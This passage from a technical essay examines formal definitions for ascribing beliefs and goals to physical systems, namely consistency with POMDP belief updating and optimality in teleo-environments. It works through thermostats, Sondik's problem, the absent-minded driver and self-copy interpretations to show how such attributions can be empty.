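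The first condition requires slightly more than it did for a reasoner, because the ascribed model must allow for the effect of the machine's actions. The second condition concerns the machine's outputs. Both conditions apply only to the ascribed POMDP, so the machine's actions can be optimal under the interpretation and still turn out badly in the real environment.

Proposition 1 in the same paper justifies treating such a machine as equivalent to the ideal one, except after an input that has zero probability under the ascribed belief. For any other input, dividing the consistency equation by E gives Bayes' rule, so the machine's next state carries the belief that the ideal machine would compute. Since the two machines start from the same belief, they make the same updates and take the same actions in response to the same inputs. The physical machine therefore achieves the value V(ψ(y)) from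 each state y under the POMDP's own model.

The machine never observes its reward, unlike a reinforcement learning program, which receives the reward as a signal. The reward function appears in the Bellman equation but not in the rule for updating beliefs. It determines which action is best for each belief, and once each state has the right output attached to it, the machine can run without the reward function. If a system did receive a reward signal, the observer would have to count the signal among the system's inputs, and it could then also change the ascribed beliefs. Without such a signal, the goal is reflected only in the machine's outputs.

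### The thermostat with a goal

The thermostat's stored reading could not represent graded beliefs about a room whose temperature persists, given a sensor that is right three times in four. It can represent certainty about such a room if the readings are exact. Suppose an observer ascribes to it a model in which heating works, but slowly:

| Room now | Probability that the room is warm next, with heating | Probability that the room is warm next, without heating |
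|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| warm | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In all four cases the room is more likely to stay as it is than to change. The observer interprets the state "cold" as certainty that the room is cold and the state "warm" as certainty that it is warm. In the state "cold" the thermostat heats, so the model gives a "cold" reading a probability of 0.6 and a "warm" reading 0.4. After a "cold" reading, J for a cold room is 0.6, which equals E times the belief attached to the next state, 0.6 × 1. For a warm room both sides are 0. After a "warm" reading, J for a warm room is 0.4, which equals 0.4 × 1. In the state "warm" the thermostat doesn't heat, and the probabilities are 0.8 for a "warm" reading and 0.2 for a "cold" one. The beliefs are consistent, and neither reading is ever subjectively impossible, unlike a changed reading in the model of a room that never changes.

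Now suppose the reward is 1 for heating a cold room, 1 for leaving a warm room unheated, and 0 otherwise. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 at every step, so with β = 0.9 its value is 10 in both states. If it failed to heat a cold room once, its value would be 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The output "heat" is therefore optimal in the state "cold", and by the same calculation "no heat" is optimal in the state "warm", so the thermostat solves the POMDP.

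This reward is given for the action itself, which makes the goal a little artificial. A more natural reward is 1 for each step on which the room is warm, minus c for each step of heating. Under the thermostat's policy, the value of being in a warm room then exceeds that of being in a cold one by (1 + c) / 0.64, or about 2.03 when c = 0.3. Heating a cold room raises the chance of a warm one at the next step by 0.3, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 2.03, or about 0.55, more than the 0.3 subtracted for heating. Heating a warm room raises the chance by only 0.1, which is worth about 0.18, less than the 0.3 subtracted. The thermostat is again optimal, now because heating makes the room more likely to be warm.

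The same comparison shows that the thermostat is optimal for any heating cost between about 0.16 and 0.73. Below this range, the best policy is to heat all the time, and above it, never to heat. An observer who accepts the model can therefore infer from the thermostat's behaviour that the trade-off between warmth and fuel lies within this range, but can't narrow it further.

This interpretation works only if the sensor is perfect. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would require graded beliefs, which the thermostat can't represent under this model.

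### Sondik's machine

A machine with graded beliefs comes from a problem that the operations researcher Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. Biehl and Virgo use his solution to show that their definition has examples. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, its inputs are 1 and 2, and it outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. When m is at least 0.1188, its next state is

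9/5 − 72 / (5m + 60) after input 1, and

−1/5 − 12 / (5m − 40) after input 2.

A different pair of formulas applies below 0.1188. These are rules for changing a number, stated without reference to probability. From the state 0.5, input 1 takes the machine to 1.8 − 72/62.5 = 0.648, and input 2 takes it to −0.2 + 12/37.5 = 0.12.

The proposed interpretation reads m as the probability that hidden state 1 holds, in a POMDP with two hidden states and these numbers:

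| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that state 1 follows state 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability that state 1 follows state 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of input 1 if the new state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability of input 1 if the new state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Reward" in state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "Reward" in state 2 | −4 | −3 |

In state 0.5, the machine outputs action 2. Before any input arrives, the probability that the next hidden state is 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for hidden state 2. For input 1, the joint probabilities with hidden states 1 and 2 are 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, so the posterior probability of hidden state 1 is 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.22) = 0.648. For input 2, the joint probabilities are 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 and 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, so the posterior is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.33) = 0.12. These posteriors are exactly the states the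 machine moves to.

The agreement holds in general. For any m with action 2, Bayes' rule after input 1 gives (9m + 36) / (5m + 60), which is the machine's first formula written as a single fraction. After input 2 it gives (m + 4) / (40 − 5m), which is the second formula.

The other half of the definition needs a correction. In *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hansen presents Sondik's problem as a marketing problem. In hidden state 1, consumers prefer the firm's brand. Action 1 is to market a luxury version of the product, action 2 is to market a standard version, and the inputs are purchase and no purchase. If the last two rows of the table are rewards, the luxury version earns 4 when consumers prefer the brand and loses 4 when they don't. But the machine markets the luxury version only when the probability that they don't is at least 0.88. At m = 0.5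 the expected immediate reward is 0 for action 1 and −1.5 for action 2, and action 1 is still better when future rewards are included.

The machine's choices make sense if the numbers are costs to minimize. This fits the original paper, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, which concerns discounted costs. Action 2 then has the lower expected cost at m = 0.5 and is optimal there.

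The column for action 1 has a smaller discrepancy. Biehl and Virgo print 0.2 where Hansen has 0.8, both for the probability of staying in state 1 and for the probability of input 1 in state 1. With costs and Hansen's discount factor of 0.9, the best point to switch actions is about 0.119 on Hansen's numbers, which matches the machine, but about 0.164 on Biehl and Virgo's. In the state 0.12, their machine therefore outputs action 2, although action 1 would have a slightly lower cost under their own table. Moving the switch to 0.164 in both the outputs and the update rule repairs the example. Such machines exist in any case, since the ideal solver of any POMDP is one.

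### Optimal behaviour without consistent beliefs

Sondik's problem also shows that a system can act optimally and still fail the definition. Hansen represents policies as *finite-state controllers*, machines with a small number of states, each with an action attached and a rule for where to go after each observation. He points out that such a controller can carry out a policy without keeping track of beliefs. For the marketing problem he finds an optimal controller with three states, which one can call A, B and C:

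| State | Action | Next state after a purchase | Next state after no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | C | B |
| B | 2 | C | A |
| C | 2 | C | B |

If it starts in the right state, this controller does what the ideal solver would do at every step, but its states can't carry consistent beliefs about consumers' preferences. A purchase in C leaves the controller in C, so C must carry a belief that a purchase doesn't change. Under action 2, the only such belief is a probability of about 0.663. A purchase in B also leads to C, and B has the same action, so B would have to carry 0.663 as well. But the controller moves from C to B when there is no purchase, which should lower the probability from 0.663 to about 0.127.

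The controller groups together beliefs that call for the same actions, now and later. Exact updating doesn't allow this, even though it doesn't worsen the controller's performance. The definition therefore depends on how a machine arrives at its actions as well as on the actions themselves. That distinction matters to someone who wants to know what a machine's memory represents, but for someone who only wants to predict what the machine will do, the controller is as good a solver as one that updates exactly.

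### The coin-flip machine

A machine that outputs the result of a fresh coin flip at every step has no interpretation as a solution to any POMDP under the definition. A Moore machine's output depends only on its state, so the flip has to happen in the transitions. The machine has two states, "heads" and "tails", and moves to each with probability 0.5 whatever the input. When all of a machine's transitions are possible, as they are here, all its states must carry the same belief. The optimal policy assigns one action to each belief, so the two states would need the same output, but one outputs heads and the other tails.

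The argument makes no assumptions about the hidden states, the model or the reward. It rules out much more than the thermostat case does, because a deterministic machine always has at least one POMDP that fits it, in which the hidden world is a copy of the machine.

The worn-out thermostat is an intermediate case. If the belief attached to "warm" allows for a "cold" reading, its two states must also carry the same belief. The interpretation then fails, because one state heats and the other doesn't. The observer can still save it by supposing that the room never changes and the sensor never errs. Every unreliable transition then follows an input that is impossible under the model, and the definition doesn't apply to such transitions. This doesn't work for the coin-flip machine, because it moves at random after every input.

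Choosing at random is sometimes sensible for a machine without memory. Kaelbling and colleagues consider a memoryless robot, which must do the same thing in all places that look alike unless it randomises. Randomising can improve its performance by giving it some chance of doing the right thing in each place. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives an example with a single sensor state and any number of actions, in which the best memoryless policy must give every action some probability. But the definition compares a machine with a solver that has perfect memory and never needs to randomise, so a memoryless robot that does the best it can fails the test if its outputs are random.

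The exclusion also depends on how the definition treats ties. Biehl and Virgo write the optimal policy as a function, so it picks one action even when two are equally good for a belief. A more lenient definition would accept any output that is among the best actions for the belief assigned to the machine's state. Under that definition, if the reward is constant across hidden states and actions, every action is optimal and the coin-flip machine solves the POMDP. Every other Moore machine would also solve a POMDP with constant reward, since each has a consistent interpretation with a single hidden state.

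## Ascribing beliefs and goals from behaviour alone

Biehl and Virgo's definition excludes Hansen's optimal controller because of what happens in its memory. McGregor and colleagues ignore internal states and ask whether a system's outputs, given its inputs, are the best possible way to pursue some goal in some environment.

The observer starts from the system's *policy*, a possibly random rule that gives its next output from its past inputs and outputs. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives. This is also a strong assumption, but the observer no longer needs to look inside the system.

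After any stretch of inputs and outputs, the system still has a policy for the rest of time. The thermostat's remaining policy after a "cold" reading is to heat now, then follow each new reading, and it is the same after one such reading as after ten. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses this property to define a policy as a probability distribution over the next output, together with a new policy for each combination of output and input that may follow. The definition refers to itself and has no starting case, but the mathematics of coinduction makes it rigorous.

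### Teleo-environments

The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs and supplies its inputs. At every step, the environment also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing". McGregor and colleagues call this a *teleo-environment*. The system never receives the success signal, which exists only in the observer's interpretation.

The ascribed goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. Further successes add nothing, whereas a POMDP sums discounted rewards over time. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of success there. The observer may then describe a system that follows such a policy as believing that it is in that environment and wanting to succeed there. McGregor and colleagues call the teleo-environment a *permissible attribution*.

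A teleo-environment combines a belief about how the world responds to the system with a goal that defines which events count as success, and there is no general way to separate the two. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the environment is usually known, and a program only has to work out the agent's rewards from its behaviour.

The noisy thermostat shows what the observer gains by ignoring internal states. In the earlier model that did not fit the thermostat's two states, the room stays as it is with probability 0.8 at each step and the sensor is right three times in four. We now add an inspector who visits once, at a random and unannounced moment after the first reading. The goal is for the inspector to find the heater on in a cold room or off in a warm one. To keep the calculation short, the model also assumes that heating has no effect on the room.

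The best policy is to heat whenever the room is more likely to be cold than warm. A long run of "cold" readings raises the probability of a cold room to at most about 0.89, since the room may have changed since the earlier readings. A "warm" reading then lowers it to about 0.48, so the heater should go off. The best action therefore depends only on the latest reading, and a policy with perfect memory would do exactly what the thermostat does. The thermostat succeeds with probability 0.75, the highest any policy can achieve. The attribution is permissible even though the consistency equation ruled out the same beliefs.

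Some attributions still fail the test. If the observer assumes that the room stays as it is with probability 0.9, then after a long run of "cold" readings and a single "warm" one, the room is still about twice as likely to be cold as warm. The best policy would keep heating, but the thermostat stops, so the thermostat is not optimal for that environment.

### Value-laden filtering

A permissible attribution describes a policy from a given moment on. The observer would like the ascribed beliefs to follow Bayes' rule as the system acts and receives inputs. McGregor and colleagues found that they do, but only if the observer conditions on something the system never observed.

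In their example, an agent succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9. The world becomes X if it succeeds and Y if it fails. Action A brings a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. The agent's inputs do not reveal which world it is in.

Ordinary Bayesian updating gives X a probability of 0.9, so an agent that now tries to maximise its chance of success from this point on would choose A. But the goal was to succeed at least once:

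| Second action | Chance of success at the second step | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

If the world is X, the agent has already succeeded and what it does next makes no difference, so it should act as if the world were certainly Y. The observer obtains this belief by conditioning on the agent's inputs and outputs and on the agent not having succeeded yet, whether or not that is true. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*, because the goal affects which belief the observer ascribes.

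The reason lies in the formula for the chance of success:

chance of at least one success = chance of success now + chance of no success now × chance of later success, given no success now.

In the example this is 0.9 + 0.1 × (the chance of success in Y). Later actions affect only the last factor. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses this to prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any history that the environment allows, the rest of the policy is optimal for the environment updated by value-laden filtering. If another continuation did better in the updated environment, replacing only that part of the policy would raise the overall chance of success, so the original would not have been optimal.

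The observer can also keep ordinary updating and change the attribution instead. *Single-success truncation* alters a teleo-environment so that, after the first success, the inputs continue as before but the success signal never returns. This doesn't change any policy's chance of at least one success. In the example, the agent now believes with probability 0.9 that it is in a version of X where no action can produce another success. Action A has no chance of success and B has a 0.1 chance, so B is again the better choice.

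Under one description, the agent is certain that it is in Y, while under the other it considers Y unlikely. B is the best action under both, so the agent's behaviour cannot distinguish them. A human agent's explanation of their reasoning might, but the framework does not use such evidence.

The noisy thermostat needs no truncation because the inspector comes only once. The thermostat's remaining policy is the same after one "cold" reading as after two, but the observer, using ordinary updating, ascribes different beliefs to it. The observer may do this because the policy is optimal under both beliefs. The theorem guarantees that the updated belief is always one the observer may ascribe, and there are usually many others. Requiring only that the policy be optimal under the ascribed belief is therefore weaker than requiring the consistency equation, which assigns one belief to each internal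 state.

### The specification theorem

A teleo-environment can be a permissible attribution without explaining much, because many different policies may be optimal for it. A better explanation would single out the system's policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* defines a teleo-environment as *specifying* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one. Its central theorem is that some teleo-environment specifies a policy exactly when the policy is deterministic.

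One half of the proof shows that a random policy may be optimal but is never the only optimal policy. Suppose a policy starts by heating with probability 0.9 and not heating with probability 0.1. It is a mixture of two policies, one that always starts by heating and one that never does. Its chance of success is 0.9 times the first policy's chance plus 0.1 times the second's. This average can't exceed the larger of the two chances, so at least one of the two policies does at least as well as the mixture. If the randomness comes later, the same argument applies to the step at which it first occurs.

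The other half takes an arbitrary deterministic policy and builds an environment around it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* calls this the *uniform testing environment*. It generates the system's inputs at random, with equal probabilities. As long as the system's outputs have all matched the policy's, each step brings success with probability 3/4. Once an output differs, success never occurs again.

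For the thermostat, starting in the state "cold", this means that the readings are random and that it must heat after every "cold" reading and not after a "warm" one. The thermostat always meets this requirement. Its chance of having had no success after n steps is (1/4)^n, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A second device might behave identically, except that it doesn't heat on the third step if the first two readings are "cold". Two such readings have probability 1/4, and the chance of no success in the first three steps is 1/64, so the second device has a 1/256 chance of never succeeding. The thermostat's policy is therefore better. The same reasoning applies to every other policy, because any difference from the thermostat will show up after some finite sequence of readings, and each such sequence has a positive probability.

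The success probability need not be 3/4, but it must be strictly between 0 and 1. An environment that specifies a policy must never make it certain that success has already occurred, since any behaviour from then on would be optimal. Every input must also remain possible while the system follows the policy, since its responses to impossible inputs would be arbitrary. Under the consistency equation, an observer could accommodate awkward transitions by treating the inputs that precede them as subjectively impossible. Requiring unique optimality rules this out, and the testing environment still meets that requirement.

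Under this attribution, the thermostat believes that its readings are pure noise and that it can succeed only by acting exactly as it does. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour this way will rarely, if ever, be fruitful. The observer must know the whole policy before specifying the environment, and the environment then adds no predictions beyond those the policy already gives.

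McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Every deterministic policy, whether a thermostat's or a chess program's, is the unique solution to some problem, so behaving optimally for some problem does not distinguish agents from other systems. This is a challenge for attempts to detect agency from behaviour, including the 2018 test by Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, which a later section describes. The theorem resembles results in decision theory, such as the representation theorems for expected utility and the complete class theorems, but those start from preferences or decision rules instead of the behaviour of a physical system.

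Random policies have permissible attributions too, though not unique ones. In the *doom environment*, success never occurs, so every policy is optimal, including the coin-flip machine's. Every action was optimal under a constant reward for the same reason. An observer therefore learns nothing about a system from the existence of a permissible attribution, and learns only that the system is deterministic from the existence of a specifying one.

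### The absent-minded driver

So far, each policy has been compared with all others, including those that would need unlimited memory. Real systems have limited resources, and *bounded rationality* is the study of good decision-making within such limits. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses terms from Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) to distinguish two approaches. The *panoramic* approach compares a system only with others in a restricted class, such as those with the same amount of memory. The *cost-theoretic* approach allows any system but subtracts a penalty for the resources it uses. McGregor and colleagues take the panoramic approach, so a policy is optimal within a class if no other member of that class has a higher chance of success.

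Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, gave a well-known example of how limited memory affects optimal behaviour. A driver in a bar is planning his journey home. The second exit off the highway leads home, with a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

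A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. With a memory he could simply continue once and then exit, for a payoff of 4. Without one he can still do better than 1 by choosing at random at each intersection. If he continues with probability p, he reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

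Tossing a coin at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, where he takes the first exit with probability 1/3, the second with probability 2/9 and neither with probability 4/9, for an expected payoff of 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3.

He must make a fresh random choice at each intersection, because if he tosses one coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff is only the average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein restate Isbell's 1957 result that randomising can be strictly better only when a decision-maker may pass through the same situation twice on one journey without being able to tell. A driver who forgets other things, but never confuses two points on the same route, has a fixed plan at least as good as any random one.

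This explains why the specification theorem can fail for restricted classes. A random policy is normally a mixture of simpler policies, one of which does at least as well. The driver's policy is a mixture of four fixed plans, including "continue, then exit", but that plan requires remembering the first intersection. Any plan that would beat the random policy is outside the class of memoryless policies. Within that class, the only optimal policy is the random one that continues with probability 2/3.

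The example fits the framework if one divides the payoffs by 4 and treats them as chances of success. Reaching home then succeeds with certainty, reaching the motel succeeds with probability 1/4, and the best memoryless policy succeeds with probability 1/3. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a simpler version with infinitely many exits, of which only the second counts as a success. The chance of success is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2.

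In this version, the observer can describe the driver as believing that he is at the start of the highway and wanting to leave at the second exit. But this description fails once the belief is updated. After he has continued once, the updated environment is one in which exiting immediately succeeds, and a driver who believed this would exit with as high a probability as possible. The memoryless driver still exits with probability 1/2. The proof of value-laden filtering depended on replacing what a policy does after a particular history with a better continuation, and a driver without memory can't follow one policy before an intersection and another after it. Such a replacement is always possible within the class of deterministic policies with unlimited memory, so their attributions update properly.

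The failure can occur without randomness. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* describes a task in which a machine must take one special action at the start and then copy a series of signals. A machine with just enough memory to copy the signals has to use part of that memory for the special action. The paper argues informally that a deterministic policy is the best possible for a machine of this size, but after the first step that policy is no longer the best way to copy signals.

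Piccione and Rubinstein also asked whether the driver should keep to his plan when he reaches an intersection. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so at any intersection he should assign probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. If he keeps that 0.6 fixed and chooses a new probability of continuing for the rest of his journey, his best choice is 1/3. So he seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

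Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that considerations at the bar and at the intersection differ, but that no inconsistency follows. Suppose the driver treats his present choice as affecting only the present intersection and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other. If he is at the first intersection, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. He is at the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so continuing and exiting are both worth 1.6 on average, and he has no reason to depart from the plan. Wei Dai, in an essay with the same title, notes that Aumann and colleagues' criterion always accepts the best plan made in advance but may accept others as well, and asks why the driver should not simply carry out the plan. McGregor and colleagues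 avoid the dispute because they judge a whole policy by its chance of success from the beginning.

### Bounded rationality and empty attributions

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality might separate fruitful attributions from ones like the testing environment, though they say they have only made a start on it. This is doubtful for the panoramic approach, because if no policy does better than the thermostat's in some environment, then no policy in a smaller class does either. Any attribution that was permissible when the thermostat's policy was compared with all policies therefore remains permissible in any class that contains that policy. The testing environment still specifies the thermostat's policy, and the doom environment still fits it.

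Restricting the class of policies can add attributions but never remove them, since each policy has to do at least as well as fewer alternatives. If the class has only one member, every environment is a permissible attribution. Some additions are useful. The absent-minded driver's random choices make sense as the best that a person without memory can do, whereas if all policies were allowed, the observer could explain them only through environments in which other policies do equally well. Limited resources can thus supply a good explanation where none existed, but the empty explanations remain. The observer also has to choose the class, and the system's behaviour doesn't determine that choice.

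Penalizing computation does rule out some attributions. Suppose we subtract a small amount c from the chance of success for each memory state beyond the first. In the doom environment, the thermostat then scores −c, while a single-state device that always heats scores 0. The thermostat is no longer optimal there, and the doom attribution fails for every system that uses more memory than it needs.

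The testing environment can still make the thermostat optimal after this change. With a success probability of 3/4 at each step, a device that always heats succeeds with probability 27/28, because it will usually have succeeded before its first mistake takes effect. The thermostat succeeds with certainty but incurs a penalty of c for its second state, so it is optimal only if c is less than 1/28, or about 0.036. But the observer can choose a lower success probability. At 0.01 per step, the device that always heats succeeds with a probability of only about 0.03, and the thermostat remains optimal for any c up to about 0.97. By making success rare enough, the observer can keep the thermostat optimal for almost any penalty below 1, the most that success can be worth.

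An observer who penalises a system for the computation it uses can also no longer judge it by behaviour alone. Two thermostats may have the same policy although one uses two internal states and the other ten. If the penalty depends on the states a system actually uses, the ten-state thermostat is never optimal, but the observer has to look inside it to find this out. If the penalty depends on the fewest states that could produce the behaviour, the two are indistinguishable again. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which proposes bounded optimality as a subject for artificial intelligence, accordingly defines an agent's program separately from its behaviour and defines optimality as having the best program for a given architecture.

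McGregor and colleagues point out that a person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework treats these as the same belief because both describe the same state of the world. They expect that explaining an agent's delays and errors would require an account of how it processes information, and much more formal machinery.

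The alternative is to limit the environments that the observer may ascribe. The testing environment for a deterministic machine with n states needs at most n + 1 states, n to track what the machine should do next and one for doom. It is in effect a copy of the machine with a success signal added. Requiring the environment to have fewer states than the machine would exclude this construction. The thermostat has two states, so it could be ascribed only one-state environments. Its actions cannot change the state of such an environment, so every policy is optimal there. If the observer also rejects environments in which all policies do equally well, no attributions remain for the thermostat.

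That verdict agrees with the view that a thermostat is too simple to have beliefs, but it follows from the rule, not from any discovery about thermostats. Counting states is also a crude measure of complexity, since chess has an enormous number of positions but its rules fit on a few pages. Saying that a strong chess program is trying to win is far shorter than listing its moves in every position, whereas a description of a thermostat's wiring is already about as short as any description of its goals.

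## Four ways an interpretation can be empty

The testing environment fits any deterministic system because the observer builds the goal out of the system's own behaviour. Definitions that look at internal states ask for more, since every state has to carry a belief and every change of state has to agree with Bayes' rule. One might expect most systems to fail. But the observer also chooses the hidden world, and a suitable choice satisfies the consistency equation very cheaply. The equation is

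if γ(y′ | y, s) > 0, then J(h′, s | y) = E(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′),

where J is the ascribed probability that the next input is s and the next hidden state is h′, and E is the ascribed probability of the input alone. To check any of the four constructions below, one works out J and E and compares the two sides.

### A hidden world with one state

Suppose the hidden world has a single state, written ∗, and the model produces each input s with some probability q(s). Every state of the machine must then have the same belief, which gives ∗ a probability of 1. J(∗, s | y) and E(s | y) both equal q(s), so the equation becomes q(s) = q(s) × 1, which is always true.

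This calculation doesn't involve γ, so the interpretation fits every machine, including the coin-flip machine and machines that jump at random. Virgo and colleagues noted in 2021 that a model without any parameter gives a trivial interpretation of every machine. The observer still ascribes an expectation about inputs, because q must have some value, but any q will do. For the thermostat, q could make "cold" readings nearly certain or very rare, and the thermostat's wiring doesn't affect the choice.

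### Beliefs that never vary

The hidden world can also be as rich as the observer likes, provided the interpretation assigns the same belief b to every state of the machine. The equation then requires J(h′, s | y) = E(s | y) × b(h′), so the next hidden state must again have the distribution b, and the next input must carry no information about it.

The corridor lamp in the first section was an example, but the beliefs can be about something much more remote. An observer may ascribe to the thermostat a probability of 0.7 that there is life on Mars, with a model in which Mars never changes and the readings are independent of it. If a "cold" reading has probability 0.5, J is 0.7 × 0.5 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.7, so the two are equal, and the same interpretation also fits a doorstop.

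Beliefs can stay constant even when the inputs carry information about the modelled world. Suppose that each day is dry with probability 0.7, independently of other days, and that each morning's input reports the previous day's weather without error. The input "wet" has probability 0.3, and its joint probability with a dry day today is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Given that input, the probability of a dry day today is therefore 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7, the same as before. A filtering interpretation concerns beliefs about the present state, and these inputs are informative only about a past one. An ideal reasoner with this model would also keep the same belief, so constant beliefs are not always a sign of error.

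Still, an observer learns nothing about a machine from beliefs that no input can alter. If every transition in the machine is possible, these are the only beliefs we can ascribe to it. An obvious remedy is to require that beliefs differ between states, and the next two constructions meet that requirement.

### A world in which only one input can occur

A light switch has two states, "up" and "down", and at each step it receives one of two inputs, "press" or "no press". A press flips the switch, and otherwise it stays as it is.

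The observer now ascribes a model in which nothing changes and nobody presses the switch, so "no press" has probability 1. The state "up" stands for a probability of 0.7 that there is life on Mars, and "down" for a probability of 0.1. When no one presses the switch in the state "up", J for life on Mars is 0.7 × 1, E is 1, and the next state is again "up", so both sides of the equation are 0.7. The state "down" works the same way with 0.1. A press is subjectively impossible in both states, so J and E for a press are both zero, and the equation holds whatever belief the next state stands for.

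Under this interpretation, flipping the switch changes its opinion about Mars from 0.7 to 0.1, which is consistent with the definition. The observer can replace these numbers with any others and Mars with any other subject. Even an unreliable switch that flips only half the time when pressed satisfies the equation.

The construction is so flexible because one of the inputs does not change the switch's state. For the thermostat, the observer needs a model in which the world changes. Suppose that, in the model, the room will be cold at the next step whatever it is like now, and the sensor always reads "cold". The state "cold" then stands for certainty that the room is cold. From either state, a "cold" reading has probability 1 and leads to the state "cold", as the equation requires. The state "warm" can stand for any belief about the room, because only a "warm" reading leads to it and the model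 excludes such readings.

Biehl and Virgo defend this freedom. They argue that if an input is impossible according to the observer's POMDP, the interpretation should not constrain how the machine responds to it. That is reasonable for an input that the observer does not expect to see, but it leaves the only thing the light switch ever does unconstrained.

The ideal solver they construct from a POMDP also needs a rule for impossible inputs, and they suggest, for example, that it keep its old belief. If a definition required every machine to follow this rule, "up" and "down" would have to carry the same belief, and the Martian light switch would not satisfy the definition. Neither would the thermostat with an error-free sensor in a room that never changes. No rule about impossible inputs affects the remaining construction, because every input in it is possible.

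### The self-copy

In a self-copy interpretation, the hidden world is a duplicate of the machine. Take any deterministic machine, and write f(y, s) for the state that follows y after input s. The observer chooses the hidden states, the model and the interpretation map as follows:

- the hidden states are the machine's own states;
- at every step the model draws an input s at random, with a fixed probability q(s) greater than zero, and moves the hidden state from h to f(h, s);
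- the machine's state y stands for certainty that the hidden state is y.

The check takes four steps:

1. In state y the ascribed belief gives all its weight to the hidden state y. So J(h′, s | y) is q(s) if h′ = f(y, s), and 0 for every other h′.
2. Adding up J over all h′ gives E(s | y) = q(s). This is greater than zero, so no input is ever subjectively impossible.
3. The machine is deterministic, so the only state it can move to is y′ = f(y, s). That state stands for certainty that the hidden state is f(y, s).
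4. The right side of the equation is therefore q(s) × 1 if h′ = f(y, s), and q(s) × 0 otherwise, which matches the left side in every case.

The argument assumed only that the machine is deterministic. If the machine has more than one state, its ascribed beliefs vary from state to state and change as inputs arrive, exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But these beliefs are always certain and always right about the modelled world, so inputs never reduce its uncertainty. Baltieri and colleagues note that something similar happens in systems without inputs. When the controller's states match those of the modelled process one to one, the beliefs are trivially concentrated on a single hidden state.

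For the thermostat, the hidden world has the states "cold" and "warm", the readings are random draws, and the new hidden state always matches the reading. An observer who called the hidden state "the temperature of the room" would be describing a room that is randomly cold or warm at each step, and a perfect sensor. The first section gave this description as one of several acceptable interpretations of the thermostat. The two interpretations consist of the same numbers and differ only in what the observer says the hidden state is.

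The self-copy relies on the definitions letting the model draw the next hidden state and the input together, so that an input can push the hidden world from one state to another. In Sondik's problem, the chance of an input depends only on the action and the new hidden state. Under that restriction, the difference counter would have no self-copy. From k, the copy moves to k − 1 whenever the input is −1. Hidden state k − 1 must never produce an input of +1, because otherwise an observer who saw +1 at k could not be certain whether the copy had gone up or down. But every hidden state is one below some other, so no hidden state could ever produce +1. The thermostat's self-copy would survive the restriction, since only one reading leads to each of its states.

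### Adding a goal to the self-copy

Biehl and Virgo also require the machine's outputs to be optimal, and the observer can ensure this by choosing the reward. Suppose a deterministic Moore machine gives the output ω(y) in state y. Its self-copy POMDP has the same hidden world as before, and the actions have no effect on it. The reward for action a in hidden state h is 1 if a = ω(h) and 0 otherwise, so the goal is to give the output that the machine already gives.

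The beliefs are consistent, as already shown. The machine also collects a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted total is 1 / (1 − β). No policy can do better, because no reward is greater than 1.

No other policy does as well, so the machine's behaviour is the unique solution of its self-copy POMDP. Suppose a rival policy gives an output different from the machine's, with probability p > 0, after a particular sequence of n inputs. The model draws each input independently with positive probability, so the sequence has a positive probability Q. Actions do not affect the hidden world, so when the sequence occurs, the world is in the same state under either policy, and the wrong output earns 0 instead of 1. The rival's expected total reward is therefore lower by at least β^n × Q × p.

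With β = 0.9 and equally likely readings, the thermostat scores 10. A second device copies it, except that it doesn't heat on the third step if the first two readings were "cold". Those two readings have probability 0.25, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81, so the device scores 10 − 0.81 × 0.25, or about 9.80. The backwards thermostat scores 0 in this POMDP but is the unique solution of another, which rewards heating in the hidden state "warm". Likewise, a traffic light that cycles through its phases regardless of its sensor readings is the perfect solution to the problem of showing red in the red phase.

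The POMDP that first gave the thermostat a goal also belongs to this family. It rewarded exactly the two things the thermostat does, and its hidden state was always the one indicated by the last reading. It differed from the self-copy only in that the probability of each reading depended on the room and the heating. This doesn't affect the check, because the probability of the input appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

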